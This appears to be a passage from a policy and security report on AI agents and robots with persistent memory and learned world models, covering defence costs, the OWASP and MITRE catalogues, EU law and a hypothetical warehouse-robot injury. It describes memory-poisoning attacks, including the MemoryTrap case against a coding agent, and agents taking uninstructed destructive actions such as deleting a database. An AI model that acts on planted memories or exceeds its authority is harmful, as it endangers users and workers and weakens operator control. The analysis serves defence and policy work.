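A repaired system may also need new safeguards, because a replacement world model can have different errors from the old one and the existing safety margins may be too small. Liu and colleagues recommend continuing to test after an attack ends and reporting how long detection and recovery take. They found no reusable benchmark that measures recovery time.

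### What separation costs

An agent that ignored strangers, kept no memory between sessions and asked before each command would resist many of these attacks, but it might be no more useful than a short script. The measured loss in performance from less drastic defences ranges from a few hundredths of a point for AM-Sentry to half of an agent's answer score for one LinEra setting.

Lin and colleagues propose a test that takes this objection seriously. Developers should choose a minimum acceptable score for legitimate work in advance, and set it above what the agent can achieve with memory switched off:

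score with memory and defences ≥ minimum acceptable score > score without memory

A defence that fails this test may be secure, but it has removed the reason for having memory.

Defences can interfere much less with an agent's work if they restrict its authority instead of its information. The maintenance agent can read any ticket and remember any directory name, provided that neither the ticket nor the remembered name can authorise deletion. It could also move suspect files to a spare disk for a month before deleting them, which uses storage but lets it act without asking. Requiring confirmation for every command would make users more likely to tell the agent to stop asking, which is the kind of request that triggers the memory trap.

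The objection is stronger when the environment keeps changing. A robot on an unexpectedly slippery floor needs to adjust immediately, but under quarantine it has to keep using the old world model until someone approves the update. It can slow down or stop in the meantime, which is safer but may mean failing the task. A fixed list of permitted actions has the same drawback, because it will sometimes exclude a good solution that its writers didn't foresee.

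## How security standards and law classify these risks

The terms "vulnerability", "patch" and "incident" come from ordinary software and fit combined AI systems unevenly. A company can fix a defect in an ordinary program by publishing an update for customers to install. Repairing a combined system may instead require searching one customer's stored records for a false entry, and the system will still make some wrong predictions after any update.

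### Vulnerability, patch and incident

The maintenance agent could have three quite different faults.

| Fault | Who is affected | What an update can do |
|---|---|---|
| A bug shows one customer's notes to another | Everyone running that version | Remove the bug |
| The world model wrongly predicts that a script is harmless | Anyone whose machine differs from the model's guess | Make such errors rarer |
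| A false note describes the backups as old build files | One company | Block similar notes, but perhaps not remove this one |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition is broad enough to include the misprediction, but a misprediction is hard to patch. Retraining the model would remove some errors but might add others, and no amount of training would let it predict which process wins a race. It makes more sense to treat the design as the vulnerability, because it allows an untrusted script to run on the basis of a predicted screen. A developer can patch that with a time limit or a real sandbox, without improving the model.

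In the false-note example, the vulnerability is whatever allowed a stranger's claim to become a trusted record. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a real case, MemoryTrap, which researchers at Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A developer copied a software project and approved the installation of a package it needed. Malicious content in the package then reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it could influence work on other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic's patch removed user memories from the system prompt.

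The article calls this the right fix for the path that Cisco found. But changing where the software places memories doesn't identify false memories that are already stored, so a user whose agent had saved the malicious text would still need to find and delete it.

The term "incident" has also become harder to apply, because US agencies now use two definitions. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on agents that go beyond their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or its data, whereas an "SI control incident" begins when an AI system takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) Actions that result from prompt injection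 or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they don't make an event a control incident.

Under these definitions, the deletion of a customer database is a cybersecurity incident if an attacker planted the false note, but it looks like a control incident if the agent interpreted a harmless request to stop asking for confirmation too broadly. An investigator can't tell which definition applies without knowing where the memory came from, and memory software often loses that information when it rewrites a record. The case of the script with the unset variable may meet neither definition, since nobody attacked the agent and it had permission to run the script.

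### What the security catalogues cover

Security teams often use published catalogues to decide what to test. OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, maintains two relevant ones. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers risks to AI agents. Its sixth category is memory and context poisoning. Other categories include supply-chain vulnerabilities, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust in agents, but none is specifically about world models.

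The second list covers applications of language models. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition in September and based its ranking partly on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives all ten categories. They include data and model poisoning and "hidden context exposure", but again there is no category for a world model's predictions.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that ATLAS added "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with separate entries for memory and for conversation threads. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as manipulating the context that an agent's language model uses, which can persistently change the agent's behaviour.

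In April 2026, Parmar found that ATLAS did not treat the dynamics of a world model, the part that predicts the next state, as a distinct attack surface. That still appears to be true. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, which they present as covering agents and language models. But ATLAS now changes every month, so a statement about what it omits can quickly go out of date. Parmar counted 84 techniques, and the May release had 101 (MITRE, 2026).

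| Catalogue | Memory poisoning | World-model dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for agents | Own category | No category |
| OWASP list for language models | No category of its own | No category |
| MITRE ATLAS | Own technique | Apparently no technique of its own |
| NIST's planned controls | Possible place in planned guidance on agents | Not among the planned use cases |

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* covers hostile data, insecure models and harm that occurs without an attacker. The first two could include poisoned memories and poisoned world models, but a request for information sets no requirements. NIST is also adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the versions for single agents and for groups of agents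 were still proposals in October 2026. The only annotated outline NIST had released was for predictive AI.

The missing category matters less for attacks that existing categories already cover. A downloaded world model with a backdoor is a supply-chain problem, and altered training records are data poisoning, whatever the model predicts. The gap is clearer when an attacker exploits the ordinary mistakes of a model that nobody has tampered with. A team could test an agent for every risk on both OWASP lists and never measure how often a false prediction leads to an action being wrongly permitted.

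Omitting world models is also defensible because almost all the evidence on them comes from research. This is the lowest of the grades in ATLAS, which ranks techniques by whether someone has shown them in research, demonstrated them on a realistic system or used them in a real attack. A list ranked by incidents will put prompt injection first and miss a new risk until it has harmed someone.

### Four European laws

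Four EU laws apply to robots with learned predictions and memory, whether or not a technique appears in a catalogue. The laws take effect at different times.

| Law | Main subject | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of products with digital elements | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for defective products | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
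| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI, including some AI in machines | 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products under the 2024 text |

The AI Act has the least certain start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers also considered whether AI in machinery should follow the Machinery Regulation instead of being directly subject to the AI Act's requirements. Manufacturers therefore have to check the amended text to see whether Article 15 applies directly to a robot, and when.

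Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. If a system continues to learn after sale, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). If the maintenance agent were a high-risk system, its record of a successful deletion would fit that description well. But it isn't clear that an agent "continues to learn" when its weights stay fixed and only its notes change.

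The article also leaves unclear whether it covers memory poisoning. It describes data poisoning as an attack on the training data, and a note in memory is not training data in the usual sense. But it also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which could include a false note when the agent reads it. These attacks are only examples under a wider duty to resist unauthorised third parties, so a developer would be unwise to conclude that the article excludes memory poisoning.

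The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning components with "self-evolving behaviour" before sale if they perform a safety function. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic must stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

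These rules give manufacturers a reason to build the separation that the previous section recommended. If a conventional laser scanner and a fixed program handle emergency stops, the learned parts may perform no safety function, so they may not need outside assessment. That could be a good outcome if the scanner can prevent the dangerous movements. Otherwise, the least predictable part of the robot may reach the market without an independent assessment.

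### A robot injures a worker

Suppose a manufacturer sells a warehouse robot in March 2027. An attacker sends the warehouse a false notice that pedestrians no longer use a certain aisle, and the robot stores the claim as a fact. A month later, its world model uses the claim to predict a clear path around a blind corner. The runtime checker approves a higher speed, and the robot breaks a worker's leg.

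Under the Product Liability Directive, software is a product, and the supplier of a defective software component can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. The worker doesn't have to prove negligence. If the robot was defective, the attacker's part in the injury doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The worker still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and its compliance with safety-related security requirements. The worker's lawyers could argue that nobody expects an unverified message to make a robot drive faster around a blind corner. They could also cite the Machinery Regulation's requirement that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious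 attempts to create a hazard. The regulation's limit on tasks and movement helps them little, because the robot was doing its job in an aisle where it was allowed to be.

The manufacturer would probably argue that the false note didn't exist when it sold the robot, because a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. This argument is stronger if the defect is the note itself than if it is that the memory software accepts what strangers tell it, since the software did that from the start. The defence also fails when a defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A court would have to decide whether the manufacturer controls a memory that it designed but whose contents came from the customer's daily work.

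Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Some countries may restrict this defence. It looks weak for memory poisoning, which both OWASP and MITRE had listed by the end of 2025. Those catalogues don't list attacks on world-model dynamics, but that wouldn't help the manufacturer much, since the test concerns available knowledge and researchers have published many such attacks.

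Proving the claim may be the worker's biggest difficulty. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that the worker has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. How readily courts will do so is unknown. The machinery rules on recording safety decisions might cover the checker's approval, but they don't clearly require a record of where the note came from.

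Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, even if there is no complete fix. A separate reporting duty covers severe security incidents. If a warehouse employee had written the same false note by mistake, there would be no malicious actor and probably nothing to report under the rule on exploited vulnerabilities, but the worker's claim for compensation could be just as strong.

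The warehouse's owner may also be liable if it connected the robot to an open mailbox or ignored warnings. That depends on each country's laws on negligence and workplace injury. The AI Act's requirements might not apply to the robot when it is sold, which would remove one source of evidence that it fell short of a legal standard.

### Do world models need new rules?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues that policy has barely begun to address world models. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, mostly poses questions for policymakers instead of recommending particular laws. Tran notes that NIST's guidance on generative AI is mainly about language models. Tran also identifies a gap in US military testing, because the Defense Department's manual requires tests of the finished system under hostile conditions but doesn't require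 checking whether the simulated world it trained in was trustworthy.

Tran suggests that regulation may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability after deployment, because some faults in a world model may become apparent only when another component acts on its prediction. It may also need safeguards that don't depend on behavioural tests, such as limits built into a system's architecture or runtime monitors that can intervene. The argument is strongest for models whose predictions are lists of numbers. It applies less to a model like Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicts screens that anyone can read, though those screens can still omit the harm.

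Some of the primer's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Tran cites the PhysCond-WMA attack on driving models, but the attack's effect on planning was small in absolute terms. Tran also warns that one corrupted input distorts every later prediction, although such disturbances often faded quickly in experiments.

Parmar goes further, arguing that world models should be treated with the same rigour as flight-control software or medical devices. This seems right for a model that can authorise a robot's movements, but excessive for one that generates practice environments for a web-search agent.

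The opposing view is that existing rules are enough because they regulate products and harms, regardless of the technology inside. The warehouse case largely supports this. The worker has a claim under laws that don't mention world models, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a checker that accepts bad predictions. NIST's approach also assumes that much of the existing catalogue of controls will apply to AI.

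This view is more convincing about compensation than about prevention. A general duty to make a robot secure doesn't require an assessor to plant a false note in its memory and check whether the world model and the runtime checker both accept it. Technical standards could require that test, and a record of where every safety-relevant memory came from, without a new law for world models. Closing the gap Tran identifies in US checks of simulated training environments would still require a change to the testing rules.
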